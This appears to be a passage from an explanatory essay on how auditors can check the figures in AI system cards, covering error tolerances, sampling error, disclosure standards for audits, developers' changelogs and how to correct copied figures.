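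| Metric | Published | Auditor's result | Records and controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 940 of 1,000 | 938 | Complete transcripts, written procedure, second person checks | Certified |
| Successful attacks | 90 of 500 | 91 | Complete transcripts, but one engineer copies the figure by hand and nobody checks it | Certified with qualification |
| Inappropriate replies about self-harm | 8 of 200 | Unknown | The developer kept the grades and deleted the transcripts | Factors prevented certification |
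| Speedup of AI training code | 16.53 times | 22.33 times | The company's own analysis has the higher figure | Inaccurate |

The second metric is as accurate as the first for practical purposes. The auditor qualifies the verdict to warn that the same engineer may copy the wrong cell into the next model card. For the third metric, the auditor can confirm that 8 of 200 is 4%, but readers might take even a partial endorsement to mean that someone had checked the replies.

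None of the four verdicts covers construct validity. The Facilities Commission reported how quickly it responded to maintenance requests, but it defined response time as the time until a manager assigned the job. Even if the figure had been calculated perfectly, tenants could not have learned from it how long they would wait for a response. The auditors explained this in their report's text, and an auditor of a system card should do the same, next to the verdict.

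### Where the 5% tolerance fails

Suppose a card reports 12 violations in 1,000 responses and the auditor finds 13. The published figure is about 8% too low, so it is inaccurate under the Texas rules. The retirement system got the same verdict for reporting 34 site visits when it had made 19. When a developer reports 20 or fewer violations, miscounting by one is enough to make the figure inaccurate. If it reports zero and the auditor finds one, the percentage error is undefined, because the Texas auditors divide by the reported figure.

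The developer could also pass by reporting 98.8% harmless responses instead of 1.2% violations. The correct figure is 98.7%, so the error would be about 0.1%. Much worse errors would pass too. If a card reports that 97% of responses were harmless and the records show 94%, the figure is within the tolerance, although the model broke the rules twice as often as the card claims.

Very large tests have the opposite problem. With 100,000 prompts, a developer could report a 50% success rate when the records show 52%, and the figure would pass. But the margin of error in a test that size is only about 0.3 points either way, so the mistake would be more than six times the margin.

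The Texas rule on sampled records also needs care. The retirement system reported 65 site visits for 2018 when the correct number was 68, an error of less than 5%. The figure still failed, because 3 of the 21 visits that auditors sampled were in the wrong period or had no supporting document. That seems right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a total that is close to correct. But 21 records are too few to test a large set of transcripts. If 10% of the grades were wrong, a random sample of 21 would still pass over a third of the time, because it would contain at most one wrong grade.

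### Separating reporting error from sampling error

The 12 and the 13 differ because of a reporting error. Sampling error is separate and comes from testing 1,000 prompts instead of every similar prompt people might send. With 13 violations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. That is a width of about 1.5 points, 15 times the 0.1-point reporting error.

The developer should correct the mistake even if it is within the margin of error, because the card's statement is about those particular 1,000 responses, and 13 of them broke the rules. The auditor should make clear that the correction hardly changes what anyone knows about the model.

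A verdict can give the two on separate lines:

| Part of the verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Published | 12 violations in 1,000 responses (1.2%) |
| Records show | 13 (1.3%). The developer's script skipped one response |
| What we checked | All 1,000 grades, with a specialist rereading every response |
| Sampling uncertainty | For similar prompts, the rate is probably between 0.7% and 2.2% |
| Controls | Written procedure, but no check on skipped responses |
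| Effect on the conclusion | None. The card claims a rate below 3% |

The line stating what the auditor checked matters most when the auditor regraded only a sample. The estimate of the reporting error then has its own margin of error, which belongs on that line rather than in the interval for the model's behavior.

Instead of using the 5% tolerance, the auditor can ask whether the correct figure would change which of two models ranks higher, cross a threshold or reverse a claimed improvement. The auditor should write down these tests before recounting anything. One extra violation changes nothing in this example, but it would matter a great deal if the developer's policy allowed at most 12.

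A pattern of small errors can also be a finding. If ten figures in a card are each off by one and all ten errors make the model look safer, chance is a poor explanation. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all ten would favor the model in only about one in a thousand such cards.

### What the auditor discloses about the audit

Readers also need to know how far to trust the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard set of disclosures, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much of that set each one contained. The table adapts the paper's six features to an audit of a published card.

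| Feature | What the auditor should state | What the 20 reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background of the team | 12 gave expertise, 3 gave background |
| What | Which claims, in which version of the card, and what would make the verdict out of date | None said when its findings would expire |
| How | How the auditor drew samples, regraded and recalculated | All gave at least an outline |
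| Access and resources | Records, staff, time and computing power | 7 gave some of this |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, contract terms, conflicts of interest | 3 gave some of this |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the audit, and where to report a mistake in it | 4 mentioned a review before publication, 5 a way for the public to send corrections |

Three principles apply to all six features. The auditor justifies each choice, such as the number of transcripts sampled. The auditor also states in the report any assumptions, such as that the company's list of runs was complete, and any limitations, such as having had no specialist to regrade the biology answers.

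The integrity result is worse than 3 out of 20 suggests. Developers wrote all three reports that disclosed something, and most of what they disclosed concerned people hired for comparison with the model. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes) scored any points on integrity, though readers rely on those groups for independence. However, the other 13 reports were developers' own papers and cards, where a question about how the company selected its auditor makes little sense. The figure of 3 out of 20 therefore understates how well developers could have done on questions that apply to them.

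Staufer and colleagues scored only whether a report included the information, so a report that states it had no review and explains why gets full marks for that item. Only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they examined called for disclosing the auditor's access and resources.

An expiry condition would be easy to add. A verdict on a system card could lapse when the developer revises an audited figure, retrains the model or changes a safeguard named in the claim. Anthropic changed such a safeguard within two days of publishing its June card.

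### The developer's reply

The Texas auditors print the agency's reply to each recommendation, with the job title of the person responsible and a date for the fix. If a reply is misleading, they answer it in the same report.

Auditors found that the Facilities Commission had included at least 2,279 routine jobs, such as rebaiting rodent traps, in repair times that were supposed to exclude them. The Commission accepted the finding but claimed that the jobs "did not materially affect the numbers reported". The auditors replied that one of the figures was off by at least 6.48%, and that they couldn't calculate the full error because the Commission's records didn't reliably separate the routine jobs from the rest. The Commission had also written that the auditors "signaled agreement" with its plans for automation, which the auditors said they hadn't reviewed.

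AI developers have the same temptation. A company whose refusal rate passes an audit could easily mention the audit in a launch post next to a claim about its monitoring, which the auditor never saw. The auditor can prevent some of this by including in the contract a sentence that the company must quote when it cites the verdict.

### Two of Anthropic's changelogs

A changelog is a dated list of the changes a publisher has made. Anthropic added one to its Claude Mythos Preview card on 8 April 2026, a day after publication, and one to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card on 11 June. The table lists the entries from both changelogs in rough order of importance.

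| Change | Card | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard against building rival models now hands flagged requests to an Opus model | June | Change to the product |
| Findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare, now match the latest version of its report | April | Outside evidence misreported |
| Figures for three benchmarks now name Fable where they named Mythos | June | Wrong label |
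| Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort and not at "max" | June | Wrong setting |
| A quotation attributed to Mythos Preview came from Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic removed it | April | Wrong source |
| Anthropic credits the Center for AI Safety's contribution to a virology test | June | Missing disclosure |
| Typos in names, spelling, formatting | Both | Presentation |

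The safeguard change comes first, although it didn't correct an error. The original text may have described the first version correctly, but anyone who used Fable 5 on 10 June had a different product from the one in the revised card. Anthropic kept the passages on how the first version affected the model's welfare and labeled them as historical. It deleted a footnote on the alignment of models with that version, which it considered no longer relevant. An auditor investigating those two days would want to read that footnote. Product changes should be listed separately from corrections, and the old description should remain available.

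The Eleos entry is hard to rank because the changelog doesn't include the old and new findings. Misreporting outside findings is serious, since readers give them extra weight, and the wording suggests that Anthropic had worked from an earlier draft. But if only a phrase changed, the entry belongs near the bottom of the ranking. The June changelog has a similar entry about "a minor error" in the description of a chart, and readers can't tell whether it was minor. The entries on labels and effort levels are better because they give both the old wording and the new.

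A wrong effort level matters mainly to people rerunning the test, who would pay for more reasoning and probably get a worse score. The misattributed quotation didn't affect any numbers, but it was in a section on the model's character, where quotations are much of the evidence.

No entry in either changelog changes a safety rate or a stated level of risk. Those figures may all have been correct, or mistakes in them may be harder to find because few safety rates have a public counterpart to check them against.

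OpenAI has handled some changes less openly. When it altered five metrics in the GPT-6 Astra launch post, outsiders learned which ones from a journalist who compared archived copies. To compare other developers, including Google and Meta, an auditor can check whether each document has a date for every version, a list of changes, the old values and a public copy of the earlier text. Anthropic's two cards have the dates, the list of changes and some of the old values.

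### Correcting the copies

A correction notice should give the page, the old figure, the new figure, the cause of the error and its effect on any conclusion. Knowing the cause helps readers judge whether other figures may be wrong for the same reason. A typing mistake probably affects one number, but a bug in a grading script could affect every test that used it.

The developer should then correct its own copies, including the launch post, slides and videos. OpenAI did not correct the video of its GPT-5 charts. Figures in documents covered by laws against false statements should be corrected first.

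The auditor can look for other copies by searching for the old figure together with the model's name. This works better for a distinctive figure like 16.53 than for a common one like 50%. It also fails when the number was right but the label was wrong. Someone who copied a score from one of the mislabeled June charts would have put Fable 5's result in a row for Mythos 5. The score hasn't changed since, so software that compares only values would miss the error. The auditor therefore has to send the dashboard's maintainers the model's name and configuration as well as the score.

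When maintainers correct a value on a dashboard, they should keep the old one visible with the date and reason for the change, because readers may have based decisions on it. If the correction affects a composite index, the maintainer has to refit all the scores and should publish them under a new version number.

Rival developers also copy figures into their own cards, so the auditor should notify any that used the uncorrected figure in a comparison. If a research paper used the figure in a calculation, its authors need to redo the calculation as well as change the number in the table. For example, a trend line that includes one of METR's time horizons from before its March correction needs refitting. Authors can post a new version of a preprint, but they have to ask the journal to correct a published article.

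The auditor should check all of these places again after about a month and add the results to the audit report, naming any that still show the old figure.
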